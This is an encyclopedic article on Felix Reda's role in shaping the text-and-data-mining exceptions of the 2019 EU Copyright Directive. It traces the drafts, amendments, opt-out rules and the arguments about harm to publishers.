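# Felix Reda and the text-and-data-mining exceptions of the 2019 EU Copyright Directive

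## What text and data mining is and why copyright law reached it

Felix Reda is a German politician and copyright researcher who sat in the European Parliament for the Pirate Party Germany from 2014 to 2019. He appears as Julia Reda in documents from that time. During his term, the European Union wrote its first rules specifically for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text, images or data to find patterns, trends or other information. Reda argued that anyone who may lawfully read a work should also be free to analyse it by computer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), usually called the Copyright Directive, only partly adopted this position. It contains two exceptions that allow mining of protected works without the rightholder's permission. Article 3, the research exception, lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions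 mine works for scientific research. Article 4, the general exception, lets anyone mine works for any purpose unless the rightholder has opted out. Lawyers and courts have since considered whether Article 4 also covers the copying of works to train AI models.

### Counting words in a journal archive

Suppose a linguist wants to know when a scientific journal began to use the word "climate" more often than "weather". Her university subscribes to the journal, so she may open any article in its archive, and she could in principle count the words by hand across seventy years of issues. Instead, she writes a program that downloads the articles, converts them from PDF to plain text, and removes page headers and line-end hyphens. The program then counts each word by year and prints a table that holds only numbers, from which nobody could reconstruct a sentence of the journal.

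In the 2019 directive, the European Parliament and Council defined text and data mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns, trends or correlations. Recital 8, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the directive's articles, also mentions sounds and images.

A linguist who counts by hand how often a word occurs in a journal does not need a licence. Copyright gives authors and publishers control over particular acts, above all copying, and reading is not one of them. Nor does copyright protect facts, such as how often a word occurs. But while a person can read an article without copying it, a program has to copy it before it can count anything, and the plain-text version that the linguist saves on her university's server is legally a reproduction.

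Reda explained this in an amendment to recital 8, which appears in Parltrack's compilation *Activities of Felix REDA related to 2016/0280(COD)*. In his view, normalisation, the conversion of texts into a uniform format, is the step that involves copyright, while the analysis that follows is a kind of reading. The Commission's draft of the recital had not mentioned normalisation, but the final version also gives it as an example of when copying occurs.

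Even a very small copy can fall under copyright. Margoni and Kretschmer (2022), in *A Deeper Look into the EU Text and Data Mining Exceptions*, point out that the EU's reproduction right covers copies in a computer's cache memory, and that as few as 11 consecutive words can meet the standard for protection. The linguist has copied far more than that, taking thousands of whole articles.

Text and data mining can also infringe the database right, a separate EU right created by a 1996 directive to protect investment in a database against extraction of its contents. This right does not depend on originality. A publisher that has spent heavily on assembling and checking an archive can therefore object when someone takes out a substantial part of it, even if the copyright in the oldest articles has expired or the archive consists of temperature readings that copyright never covered. A single download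 can require permission under both copyright and the database right.

### Why the exception for temporary copies did not help

EU law already had a list of copyright exceptions, in Article 5 of the copyright directive of 2001 (Directive 2001/29/EC). Only the exception for temporary copies was compulsory, and member states could choose which of the others to adopt, according to *Copyright in the digital single market* (Madiega, 2016), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Counting the words in a set of texts could therefore infringe copyright in one country and fall under an exception in another, such as the United Kingdom, and a project with partners in several countries had to take all of their laws into account.

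The compulsory exception, Article 5(1), covers copies that a computer makes and discards in passing, for instance while displaying a web page. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process that serves a lawful use or a network transmission, and have no economic significance of its own. A mining program arguably qualifies if it loads one article into memory, adds its words to a tally and wipes the memory before opening the next. Under recital 9 of the 2019 directive, some mining needs no other exception.

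The linguist cannot easily work that way. She will want to rerun her program when she finds a mistake in it. A reviewer may ask to check her figures against the texts, and a colleague may want to use the same archive next year to answer another question. So the collection stays on the server for months or years, and a copy kept on purpose is neither transient nor incidental. Recital 18 describes the uncertainty users faced when their copies did not meet every condition of Article 5(1).

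Contracts made matters worse. Recital 10 notes that a university's licence to read a journal could exclude mining. Even a researcher with paid access to every article, and perhaps a national research exception, could then breach the licence by mining them.

### The Commission's proposal of September 2016

On 14 September 2016 the European Commission, the institution that drafts EU legislation, put forward a remedy. Its explanatory memorandum, printed with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), shows that it had weighed four options:

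- self-regulation by industry, with no new exception;
- an exception for non-commercial scientific research;
- an exception that allowed research for commercial purposes but limited who could rely on it;
- an exception with no limit on who could rely on it.

The Commission judged an exception with limited beneficiaries to be the most proportionate option. Article 3 of its draft therefore let research organisations mine works for scientific research if they had lawful access to them, meaning they were already entitled to read them. The draft defined a research organisation as a university, an institute or another body whose primary goal was research. It also had to operate on a not-for-profit basis, reinvest all its profits in research or pursue a public-interest mission that a member state recognised. A body did not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it had preferential access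 to its results.

The draft allowed a university to mine for commercial purposes, such as developing a product with a drug company. The drug company could not rely on the exception to mine on its own, and neither could a newspaper or a self-employed programmer.

The proposed exception was fairly generous to those it covered. Every member state would have to adopt it, and it applied to the database right as well as copyright. Its contract override made any contract term against such mining unenforceable. CLARIN's *EC's Proposal for the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*, a commentary from a European research infrastructure for language data, welcomed these terms as potentially a major step forward but called the exclusion of company-controlled bodies "rather disappointing".

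CLARIN also regretted that the exception would not override technological protection measures, the technical locks that prevent copying or restrict access. It was right in practice, because the law did not allow the linguist to break a lock herself, so she had to wait for the publisher or the state to open it. But she still had the right to mine, because Article 6 of the draft carried over a 2001 rule that member states must step in if rightholders do not voluntarily give the beneficiaries of an exception the means to use it.

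### What Articles 3 and 4 say

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the Commission's research exception and extended it to cultural heritage institutions: publicly accessible libraries and museums, archives, and film or audio heritage institutions. They also added the general exception. *Modernisation of European copyright rules*, the European Parliament's official history of the legislation, connects this addition with the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence.

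| | Article 3 (research exception) | Article 4 (general exception) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Access | Works to which the institution has lawful access | Lawfully accessible works |
| Contract terms against mining | Unenforceable | Enforceable |
| Keeping copies | For scientific research, including checks on results, with appropriate security | As long as necessary for the mining |
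| Opt-out by the rightholder | Not possible | Possible, if express and made in an appropriate manner |

Under Recital 14, lawful access includes access through subscriptions and open access licences, and access to anything freely available online. This settles a doubt that CLARIN had raised about the 2016 draft. When a university subscribes, its staff and students have lawful access too. Neither article obliges publishers to grant access, though, so a university that cannot afford a journal cannot mine it.

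A rightholder can opt a work out of the general exception by expressly reserving the rights to it in an appropriate manner. For content that is publicly available online, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as its example of an appropriate manner, and recital 18 treats such means as the only appropriate ones. The recital includes metadata and the terms and conditions of a website or service among these means. For other content, a rightholder may use a contract or a unilateral declaration.

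Suppose a drug company subscribes to the same journal as the linguist's university, and the publisher puts a clause against mining into both subscriptions. Article 7(1) protects Article 3 from such clauses, so the publisher cannot enforce it against the university. Article 7(1) does not protect Article 4, which the company relies on, so the clause binds the company and works as an opt-out. The company may read every article but needs a further licence to run the word count. If the publisher had reserved nothing, the company could run it, but would have to delete its copies once it no longer needed them for mining. The university may keep its copies so that others can verify the results.

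The two exceptions are more alike in how they treat technical locks, because Article 7(2) applies the 2001 rule about access to the means of using an exception to both. COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, warns in its guide *TL DR Article 7 Contractual and Technological Override* that locks can still significantly inhibit uses that the law allows. Article 3 also lets rightholders take measures to protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, such as checking users' identities, provided the measures go no further than that aim requires.

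Both exceptions remain subject to the "three-step test" under Article 7(2). This older principle confines exceptions to special cases and forbids them from conflicting with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudicing the rightholder's legitimate interests. Under recital 17, member states should not compensate rightholders for mining. The reasoning is a little odd. It is that the harm would be minimal because the exception is limited to bodies that carry out scientific research, but the conclusion covers the mining "exceptions" in the plural, including the general exception, which has no such limit.

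The article numbers changed between the drafts and the final directive. In the Commission's proposal and the amendments to it, including those from 2017, "Article 4" is the exception for digital teaching, which became Article 5. The general exception for text and data mining, now Article 4, was Article 3a until the last renumbering.

### From proposal to law

The Commission proposes a directive of this kind, and Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text. In Parliament, a committee does the detailed work under a rapporteur, the member who leads work on the proposal, while the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow it for them. The full Parliament then votes on a negotiating position. Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle their differences in a closed negotiation called a trilogue, and Parliament and the Council vote on the result. A directive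 requires member states to change their own laws by a deadline.

The main dates, for which the European Parliament's history and Reda's own page on the reform are useful guides, were these:

- **14 September 2016:** The Commission presents its proposal.
- **12 October 2016:** Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee appoints Therese Comodini Cachia, a Maltese member of the centre-right EPP group, as rapporteur. Axel Voss, a German member of the same group, replaces her in June 2017.
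- **25 May 2018:** The member states' ambassadors agree on the Council's position.
- **20 June 2018:** The Legal Affairs Committee adopts its position.
- **5 July 2018:** The full Parliament refuses to open negotiations on that basis, by 318 votes to 278.
- **12 September 2018:** Parliament adopts a revised position by 438 votes to 226. Article 3a is in it, but as a provision that member states need not adopt, as IFLA's *The European Parliament's position on the Digital Single Market Directive* (2018), a summary by the international library federation, explains.
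- **October 2018 to 13 February 2019:** The three institutions negotiate. In January a note from the Council of the European Union (2019) still lists the "optional or mandatory nature" of Article 3a as unresolved. The final text makes it mandatory.
- **26 March 2019:** Parliament approves the agreed text.
- **15 April 2019:** The Council approves it.
- **17 May 2019:** The directive appears in the EU's Official Journal. Member states have until 7 June 2021 to write it into national law.

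The public dispute behind these votes was mostly about a new right for press publishers and the duties of platforms such as YouTube to keep infringing uploads off their services. Margoni and Kretschmer observe that the mining articles attracted far less attention during drafting.

From November 2014, Reda was rapporteur for Parliament's review of the 2001 directive, which led to a resolution of 9 July 2015 that called on the Commission for an ambitious reform but changed no law. He had a weaker position on the 2016 proposal, as shadow rapporteur for the Greens/EFA group in the Legal Affairs Committee, which led on the file, and for the Internal Market Committee's opinion. The European Parliament's *Felix REDA*, his official profile, describes a shadow rapporteur's task as following progress and negotiating compromise texts with the rapporteur. He could table amendments, and Parltrack lists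 244 of them, but Comodini Cachia and then Voss were responsible for the drafting.

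## Reda's case for letting everyone mine what they may read

Reda gave his reasons most fully in a Science|Business interview, *I'm confident of a mandatory text and data mining deal for researchers* (2015), a year before the Commission published its proposal. At the time, journal publishers automatically blocked mining programs and issued special licences to academics and university libraries that wanted to use them. The publishers were campaigning to keep regulating mining themselves. Reda agreed that the licences were cumbersome, but his main objection was that nobody should need one.

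### From reading to mining

Reda started from the rule that copyright does not protect facts. He said people had mined texts by hand for centuries, for example by counting words to find out who had written something.

A computer has to copy a text to analyse it, and Reda called this copy a technical by-product. He compared it with the temporary copies a network makes when somebody opens a web page, which EU law already exempted, and wanted mining exempted too. The comparison is not exact, because the linguist in the earlier example keeps her copies. But in both cases the copy only lets people do something they were already free to do, and that similarity is enough for his argument.

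Researchers who want to mine a journal can usually read it lawfully already, and their universities have often paid the publisher a great deal for access. Reda concluded that the publisher was not entitled to sell them a second licence for mining. He added that scientific publishers were among the most profitable companies in the world and left most of their quality control to researchers on public salaries. He therefore saw no need for the law to "invent additional markets" for them.

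That remark works against scientific publishers, but the rule Reda wanted covered every kind of work. Photographers and local newspapers do not depend on university budgets or unpaid reviewers, so against them he had to rely on his arguments about facts, copies and access.

### Commercial use, journalists and start-ups

By the time of the interview, the Commission had made clear that it wanted an exception of some kind. According to Reda, scientific publishers had therefore begun lobbying to limit it to non-commercial use. He saw no factual basis for this distinction. Researchers increasingly depend on company money and publish in for-profit journals, so a lot of ordinary academic work has a commercial side. He also thought that mining did rightholders no harm. Reda refused to treat the limit as a compromise, as publishers presented it. Copyright had grown for decades, he argued, and the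 law had to move decisively towards free re-use before anyone could call it balanced.

Reda (2015), in *Draft Report on the implementation of Directive 2001/29/EC*, had similarly argued that a non-commercial condition on photographs of public buildings discourages the many internet users who are also producers from trying new ways to earn money, such as micro-payments.

Reda also objected to the Commission's 2016 draft, which instead limited who could mine. In *Article 3 of the proposed EU copyright reform/expansion*, an undated page on his website, felixreda.eu, he warned of a "chilling effect" on discoveries in the public interest, because the draft left out journalists, independent researchers, hobbyists and companies. A journalist who ran the linguist's program on the same archive, through her newspaper's subscription, would still have needed the publisher's permission. Reda feared that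 the draft would also put European start-ups in research and AI at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

One of his complaints on that page goes too far. He wrote that the proposal would keep research institutions from commercialising their breakthroughs, but the Commission's draft let a university mine for commercial purposes, including together with a company. The difficulty would have come later, when the university's researchers founded their own company and wanted to continue the mining there.

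Reda had academic support for a broader exception. He quoted the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, which wanted the law to permit mining for journalism, commercial research "and for any other purpose". The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition found that the restriction "lacks a substantive justification" and expected it to make the law fragmentary and incoherent. Martin Senftleben, a law professor, thought a more flexible approach would help start-ups and produce new services in data analytics. Reda chose these passages for a campaign page. They concern legal principle and expected benefits, and do not measure how mining affects publishers' income.

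### From "all purposes" to "research purposes"

Reda had already tried to get the European Parliament to adopt his principle. His draft report of January 2015, written as rapporteur for the review of the 2001 directive, called for mining to be allowed "for all purposes", as long as the person doing it had permission to read the work. Parliament kept the reading condition in its final resolution, *Harmonisation of certain aspects of copyright and related rights* (2015), but wanted only to "properly assess the enablement" of mining, and only for research purposes. That wording committed Parliament to very little, and the limit to research left out most of the people Reda had in mind.

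The new wording came out of negotiations between the political groups. According to the European Parliament's *Compromise amendments*, it replaced amendments to the paragraph by members including Therese Comodini Cachia and Axel Voss, who later became the two rapporteurs for the Copyright Directive. On his page about the report, Reda quotes Comodini Cachia, the EPP's shadow rapporteur in 2015, as saying that the report had fallen into the trap of a polarised view and needed amendments to balance rightholders and users.

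Parliament also narrowed two related paragraphs. Reda had asked for an exception for any kind of educational or research activity, and Parliament confined it to accredited activities with a link to a recognised institution. He had also written that technological measures should not hinder the use of exceptions. Parliament replaced this with a statement that contracts should not waive exceptions. The Commission's proposal the following year was much closer to the resolution than to Reda's draft. It favoured institutions and overrode contracts, but left technological measures in place.

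In the interview, Reda admitted that the compromise was "a lot less conclusive" than his own text. He thought many members were still afraid to ask for specific new freedoms, even though they generally agreed that the law placed too high a burden on researchers. But he was confident that the evidence would lead the Commission to propose a mandatory exception. The Commission did propose one, although it covered only research organisations.

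### The amendments of 2017

Reda then tried to widen the proposal in both committees where he was a shadow rapporteur. Parltrack dates his amendments in the Legal Affairs Committee to 28 April 2017. By then the rapporteur had already moved much closer to his position. On 10 March, Comodini Cachia's *Draft Report on the proposal for a directive of the European Parliament* (2017) had proposed that anyone with lawful access to a work should be free to mine it, provided the copies were used for nothing else.

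Most of Reda's amendments appear twice, once for each committee. In the table, amendments 311 to 337 are from the Internal Market Committee and 538 to 564 are from the Legal Affairs Committee.

| Subject | Amendments | Comodini Cachia's draft | Reda's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine, and why | 311, 320, 538 | Any person with lawful access, for any purpose | Any individual or entity, public or private, with lawful access, for any purpose |
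| Datasets for researchers without access | 329, 547 | Publishers must supply them and may recover formatting costs | The same duty, with better datasets and a cap on costs |
| Contracts and technical locks | 330, 548 | Commission's text: no contract may forbid mining | Legal protection of locks also gives way |
| Security measures | 332, 554 | Commission's text: allowed where necessary | No technical limits on the exception |
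| Storage of datasets | 337, 559 | A state-designated facility, for verification only | A similar facility |
| Publicly funded research | 564 | No such rule | Open format, no licence restrictions on re-use |

Amendments 320 and 538 would have changed the most, by removing the requirement that mining serve scientific research. The drug company, the newspaper and the self-employed programmer could then all have run the word count on a journal they subscribed to. Parltrack prints deleted and added words in one run, so it is unclear whether the text of the new paragraph still mentioned lawful access. Reda clearly assumed this condition, since he included it in his definition of a beneficiary in amendment 311 and in his rewritten recital 8. In recital 9 he called for legal certainty "for all potential users".

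Much of this came from Comodini Cachia. Reda's account of normalisation in recital 8, for instance, repeats her draft almost word for word. But Reda had already proposed the principle of mining for all purposes two years before her draft.

The duty to supply datasets also came from Comodini Cachia. It applied to rightholders who market works primarily for research. The publisher of the linguist's journal would have had to give a university that could not afford the journal a version suited to mining, and could have charged for the formatting. Comodini Cachia wanted datasets that allowed "only text and data mining". Reda left out "only" and asked for datasets "optimised" for mining "all aspects of the works". He also limited the charge to what was necessary to cover the formatting.

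Reda and Comodini Cachia both wanted each member state to designate a facility to store mined datasets so that others could check the results. Comodini Cachia added this requirement to the Commission's paragraph on best practices, which publishers and research organisations were to agree on between themselves. Reda replaced that paragraph with the requirement.

The changes to technical locks were Reda's own. Under amendments 330 and 548, the law would no longer have protected locks that blocked mining, so the linguist would not have had to wait for someone else to open them. A related amendment by Reda would have expressly allowed users with legal access to break locks where an exception required it. He argued that requiring rightholders to open the locks achieves little because online marketplaces and other suppliers usually apply them. This may be true of e-books, but it fits journals poorly,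 since publishers themselves were blocking the mining programs.

Amendments 332 and 554 are harder to defend. The Commission had let rightholders protect the security and integrity of their networks where necessary. Reda's amendments replaced this permission with a ban on any technical limit to the exception. Publishers had warned that traffic from mining could halt their systems, and under Reda's wording even a modest cap on download speed might have been illegal. He appears to have offered the storage facility in recital 12 as the answer to heavy traffic, but a facility for checking old results would not have reduced the load from people mining an archive for the first time.

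Amendment 564 had no counterpart in Comodini Cachia's draft. It would have required publicly funded research data and articles to be available in an open format suited to mining, without licence restrictions on re-use. Reda wanted this to benefit small companies and start-ups as well as researchers. The amendment went well beyond mining, because it would also have allowed people to republish articles and given access to those who had none.

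The European Parliament's *Voting List* (2018) shows that Nessa Childers, Max Andersson, Michel Reimon and Brando Benifei co-signed the six amendments in the Legal Affairs Committee. Voss, who was rapporteur by then, recommended that the committee reject all of them except 559, on storage. He also opposed the wide exception and the duty to supply datasets that Comodini Cachia had proposed, so Reda had lost an ally when Comodini Cachia left. A week earlier, the Parliament's *Draft List of Compromise Amendments* (2018) had listed amendment 538 among those that a single compromise text was to replace.

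The other committees would not go as far as Reda either. IFLA reported that the Internal Market Committee adopted its opinion on 8 June by 19 votes to 7, with 6 abstentions. According to felixreda.eu, that committee wanted to add only cultural heritage institutions to the exception's beneficiaries, while the Industry Committee wanted to add small start-ups less than three years old.

### Does mining harm a market?

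Reda said in 2015 that mining does no harm to rightholders. He offered no figures for this, and the claim is stronger for some kinds of harm than for others.

Reda's argument is strongest for ordinary sales. A table of word counts doesn't replace a subscription, and a researcher who needs to read the articles still has to pay for them. Publishers also feared that unscrupulous researchers would resell the copies. Neither Reda nor Comodini Cachia proposed to allow that, since the exception covered only copies made for mining. But more copies on more servers make leaks more likely, and Comodini Cachia thought that rightholders needed protection against other uses of the datasets.

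Lost licence income is a harder question. Publishers were already issuing licences for mining, and a broad exception would have removed the need for them, including those a drug company might have paid well for. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether publishers should have had the right to charge, which is the point in dispute. A publisher cannot prove its case by pointing to the lost fees, because it can charge them only if the law requires a licence, and Reda cannot show that no market suffers simply by calling the licensing market an invention.

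The Commission made a more cautious argument, for a narrow exception. It wrote in recital 13 of its draft that rightholders needed no compensation because the harm should be minimal "in view of the nature and scope of the exception". Reda used the same words in his recital 10 for an exception open to everyone. Comodini Cachia at least gave a separate reason, arguing that publishers lose little when people who already have access convert the texts themselves, and that publishers who do the conversion may ask for payment. This is plausible for journals, but she gave no figures for it in her explanatory statement.

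The argument that facts are free is weaker for some databases than for journal articles. A company that sells temperature readings may have spent its whole budget on collecting them, and the database right protects that investment. Reda's exception would have let a subscriber extract the readings to mine them, but not republish them. If the subscriber then sold competing forecasts, the company could reasonably say that it had lost customers because of the mining.

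The three-step test might have caught such cases, since it forbids exceptions from conflicting with the normal exploitation of a work. In his 2015 draft report, Reda had cited the test as a reason why mandatory exceptions would not hurt rightholders. Two years later he proposed deleting the reference that applied it to the new exceptions, and his version of recital 6 described them as already designed to meet it. The deletion would have given users more certainty, but a rightholder with an unusual and well-founded complaint would have lost the provision best suited to it.

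### Does paying to read include paying to analyse?

A publisher can answer Reda that a subscription pays for particular uses. If the contract excludes mining and the publisher sells it separately, the university has paid only for reading. Reda would have to reply that the publisher can sell mining separately only because copyright happens to cover the copy a program makes to mine the text. A publisher can't charge readers extra for taking notes or counting words with a pencil, and it would have no more control over a program if the program didn't have to make a copy.

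This is a good reply legally, but it does not settle what subscribers would pay. Under Reda's rule, publishers could still have raised the price of access for everyone to make up for lost income from mining licences. A small college that never mines would then have paid part of the cost for a drug company that mines every day. Reda did not discuss this in the interview.

The argument from payment does support Reda's case against limiting the exception to research organisations. The drug company has also paid for its subscription, quite possibly at a higher rate than the university. If paying to read entitles the university to mine, it is hard to see why it should not entitle the company to do the same.

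The same argument does not work for the open web, where readers usually pay nothing. Many sites depend on advertising, and nobody sees the advertisements when a program downloads the pages. Reda's 2015 formula required permission to read, not payment, so it covers these pages too. To justify mining them, he has to rely entirely on the claim that mining is a form of reading.

The duty to supply datasets is hard to reconcile with Reda's argument, because it would have helped research organisations that had not paid for access. They would have paid for the formatting but not for the articles. A university department that wanted to mine a journal but had little interest in reading it would have had a good reason not to subscribe.

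## The case for narrower rules and the compromise with an opt-out

Scientific publishers already had a mining business to defend. Copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz writes in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* (2019) that they knew their archives held information beyond the articles themselves, and that some sold mining as a paid service. A drug company might pay to learn which compounds and side effects appear together across fifty thousand articles, even if no author noticed the pattern. The publisher collected those articles, so it has a fair claim to some of the collection's value.

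Reda answered that facts are free and that a subscriber should not need a second licence to look for them. His rule would still have let publishers sell better tools or cleaner data to anyone who preferred not to do the work. But he also wanted publishers to supply research organisations with datasets, charging only the cost of formatting, and this threatened their sales to universities. The member states sided with the publishers on licensing. The Council wrote in its April 2018 draft that rightholders "should remain able to license" mining that no mandatory or older exception covered.

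The fear that researchers would resell copied articles is a weaker reason for a narrow exception, because no draft would have allowed resale and lawmakers could reduce the risk of leaks by regulating storage. By September 2018 Reda accepted that companies must delete their copies when they finished mining.

Publishers had a stronger case about server load. The European Commission foresaw "a potentially high number of access requests" and let rightholders protect their systems. The Council added that these measures should not make researchers' mining "excessively difficult". This was better than the ban on technical limits that Reda proposed in 2017, because it restrained publishers who blocked mining programs but still let them protect their servers. Reda did not repeat the proposal in 2018.

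The Commission's case for confining the exception to research rested partly on its view that rightholders would then lose very little. If every company may mine for free, lawmakers can no longer assume that the loss is small, so they have to either compensate rightholders or let them refuse mining through an opt-out.

Reda replied that the limit shut out journalists, start-ups and others. The Commission's own recital 8 gives him some support. There the Commission described mining as "prevalent across the digital economy" and then argued that researchers in particular stood to gain from it, which is a good reason to include researchers but not to exclude everyone else.

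### Voss and his predecessor

On felixreda.eu, Reda wrote that Axel Voss had distanced himself from Comodini Cachia's broad exception and that the EPP group now opposed it. Voss had backed a different text before he took over as rapporteur. In the same round as Reda's amendments of 2017, he and two EPP colleagues, Angelika Niebler and Christian Ehler, signed an amendment to the first paragraph of Article 3. The amendment is on the European Parliament's voting list, and it could pass only if Comodini Cachia's version failed.

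After the plenary vote of September 2018, Voss said in EU Reporter's *#CopyrightDirective* (2018) that the reform should adapt the law to technical development but also "support artists' creations and protect works of publishers and journalists". This fits a cautious approach to mining, but he was talking about the reform as a whole, and the remark does not explain why he rejected his predecessor's exception in particular.

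### The Council's optional exception

The opt-out first appeared in the Council. Hugenholtz credits a proposal by the Dutch delegation, and Margoni and Kretschmer repeat this, citing him. No country is named in the Council's notes. According to the April 2018 note, the exception was added "at the request of many delegations", which is compatible with a Dutch proposal that others supported.

Estonia chaired the Council's meetings in late 2017, and its compromise text of 28 November contains an early version of the opt-out. Member states could allow anyone to make temporary copies that formed "an integral part" of mining, provided the user had lawful access and the rightholder had not expressly reserved the use. A rightholder could reserve it by contract, declaration, metadata or a technical lock.

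The provision had become Article 3a by the time of the Council's progress note of 13 December. The note presents it as a way to resolve doubts about the older exception for temporary copies, for example when a program mines public web pages without keeping anything permanently. A number of delegations supported the idea and a couple opposed it.

COMMUNIA scathingly criticized the new exception in *The Estonian Presidency’s new (and optional) TDM exception*. It argued that the older exception arguably covered temporary copies already, that governments could ignore the new one, and that rightholders could void it. It preferred the existing uncertainty. The criticism is fair for a program that deletes each page after reading it, but less convincing for temporary copies with economic significance of their own, because the older exception excludes them.

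In the spring of 2018, some delegations tried to narrow Article 3a further, for instance to works that are free to read online. According to the Council's April note, a majority refused, so subscription journals remained covered. COMMUNIA's *Proposed Council compromise on TDM* (2018) still found that the Council had done little about the main problems.

### Voss's draft and the committee vote

On 24 May 2018, the day before the Council settled its position, Voss circulated his *Draft compromise amendments on Text and data mining* (2018). He adopted the opt-out but made the exception compulsory for member states. Anyone could mine works "lawfully available online" unless the rightholder had reserved them in a machine-readable format. The copies no longer had to be temporary, but users had to delete them when they had finished.

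Press publishers could also opt out by listing their websites at a central point online. Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions could mine text and data for scientific research on a not-for-profit basis, and contracts could not prohibit this.

In *Can Voss salvage the text and data mining exception?*, COMMUNIA called this a substantial improvement on the Commission's draft and preferred it to the Council's. It liked the machine-readable requirement, because a program can check such signals on millions of pages, and wanted the central list extended to all rightholders. It objected mainly to the word "acquired". Researchers could mine works to which they had "acquired" lawful access, and a court might take that to mean works for which they had actively concluded a licence.

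The compulsory exception lasted less than four weeks. In its June report, the Legal Affairs Committee put the general exception in a separate Article 3a and made it optional for member states. The committee also replaced all of Article 3 with a compromise text, so under the rules in Parliament's voting list, Reda's six amendments to that article fell without separate votes.

The list also shows that, in case the compromise failed, Voss recommended the Internal Market Committee's version of the first paragraph and opposed the Industry and Culture Committees' versions.

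### Reda's amendments of September 2018

On 5 September, a week before the plenary vote, Reda tabled 21 amendments to the directive, almost all on behalf of the Greens/EFA group. Amendments 14 to 16 dealt with mining and repeated Voss's May draft nearly word for word. Amendment 15 even kept a reference to "paragraph 1 b)", a label that made sense only in the layout of Voss's text.

| | Reda, 2017 | Voss, May 2018 | Reda, September 2018 |
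|---|---|---|---|
| Works openly online | Anyone may mine, with no opt-out | Anyone may mine, unless the rightholder opts out in machine-readable form | Same as Voss (14) |
| Press publications | No special rule | Publishers may opt out through a central list | Same as Voss (14) |
| Research exception | Not needed, since everyone may mine | Research and heritage institutions, on a not-for-profit basis | Same as Voss (15), alongside the Commission's paragraph |
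| Other users with a licence | May mine regardless of the contract | A licence to copy includes mining, unless the contract excludes it and the rightholder also opts out in machine-readable form | Same as Voss (16) |
| Technical locks | Lose legal protection if they block mining | No new rule | No new rule |
| Security measures | No technical limits on mining | Allowed where necessary | Commission's similar rule unchanged |
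| Storage | State-designated facility | Delete after use; states may let trusted bodies keep research copies | Same as Voss (14 to 16) |
| Datasets for researchers without access | Publishers must supply them | No such duty | No such duty |

The wording is the same, but Voss would have replaced the Commission's first paragraph, while Reda would have kept it and added new ones. That paragraph let universities mine for scientific research without a not-for-profit condition, so under Reda's version a university working with a drug company could still have relied on it. Heritage institutions, which the Commission had left out, would have had only the not-for-profit version.

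Even so, Reda had conceded a lot since 2017. Rightholders could now refuse mining by companies, journalists and hobbyists, and news publishers had an extra way to refuse it. The concession to news publishers is hard to reconcile with his earlier concern for journalists, who would often want to mine other newspapers.

Reda gave no reasons in the amendments, and his page on Article 3 argues for a broader exception without mentioning the amendments. The committee's version let each government decide whether companies could mine, whereas Reda's amendments would have required every member state to allow it on the open web, subject to the opt-out.

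### Parliament's vote and the trilogue

Parliament adopted none of Reda's three mining amendments. A Council note of 25 September 2018 numbers the Greens' amendments 194 to 214, which would make these three 207 to 209, and lists none in that range as adopted. The note lists only amendments that passed, so Reda's may have lost a vote or lapsed when Parliament accepted the committee's Article 3.

CREATe's *European Parliament adopts position on Copyright Directive* (2018), a notice from a British copyright research centre, records 39 abstentions in the vote on the revised position. That vote covered the whole package, so it is weak evidence of how much support any particular rule on mining had.

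Parliament's text kept Article 3a optional but made it broader than the Council's version. The exception was not limited to temporary copies, though the copies could be used only for mining. Rightholders could opt out through any express reservation, "including by machine readable means". A new recital gave the exception's purpose as encouraging innovation in the private sector.

The negotiators combined the two versions. The Council's table of 19 December 2018, drawn up after the fifth trilogue meeting, strikes out "temporary" and lets users keep copies for as long as mining requires. For works publicly available online, it treats machine-readable metadata as the only appropriate way to opt out, which is close to what Voss had proposed in May. The final directive is looser, because it also counts a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means.

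The same table puts the words that made the exception optional in square brackets, with a note that the text would be adapted once the negotiators had decided. They reached a political agreement at their last meeting, held from 11 to 13 February 2019 according to the Council's table of 16 February. COMMUNIA's *Text and Data Mining* confirms that the agreed text made Article 3a mandatory. Hugenholtz credits the change to Parliament. If he is right, its negotiators obtained more than Parliament had voted for the previous September.

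### What a small company could do

Suppose a company with five employees tracks the prices of building materials. It wants to copy openly readable web pages, some of them from news sites, and articles from an engineering journal to which it subscribes. It keeps the copies for several weeks, too long for the exception for temporary copies. Leaving national exceptions aside, its position would be as follows:

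| Text | Openly readable web pages | Subscribed journal articles |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2016 | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Reda, 2017 | May mine them | May mine them, even if the contract forbids it |
| Reda, September 2018 | May mine them unless the site opts out in machine-readable form; news publishers may also use the central list | May mine them if its licence allows copying, unless the contract excludes mining and the publisher also opts out in machine-readable form |
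| Parliament, September 2018 | May mine them unless the site expressly opts out, but only in countries that adopt Article 3a | The same, and a clause in the contract is enough to opt out |
| Final directive, 2019 | May mine them in every member state unless the site opts out by machine-readable means, including its terms and conditions | May mine them in every member state unless the publisher opts out, for instance in the contract |

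The entry for journals under Reda's 2018 text depends on how one reads amendment 14. An article behind a subscription might count as "lawfully available online", in which case the company could mine it unless the publisher had opted out in machine-readable form. The table uses the narrower reading because amendment 15 has a different phrase for works that somebody has acquired access to.

Reda's 2018 text and the final directive give the company similar rights on the open web, but they differ more on journals. On the narrower reading, if a licence allowed only reading, Reda's text would have given the company no right to mine, whereas the final directive lets it mine if nobody has objected. But if the licence also allowed copying, Reda's text would have protected the company better, because a contract clause could not have stopped the mining without a machine-readable signal as well.

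### Reda's influence and the verdicts on the result

Like Reda's September amendments, Article 4 binds every member state and requires a machine-readable opt-out for works on the open web. Both provisions were already in Voss's May draft, however, and the opt-out itself came from the Council. Reda's 2015 draft report may have helped get mining for all purposes onto the agenda, but none of the published drafts shows that the wording of Article 4 came from him. The trilogue tables do not name the people who pressed for a mandatory exception.

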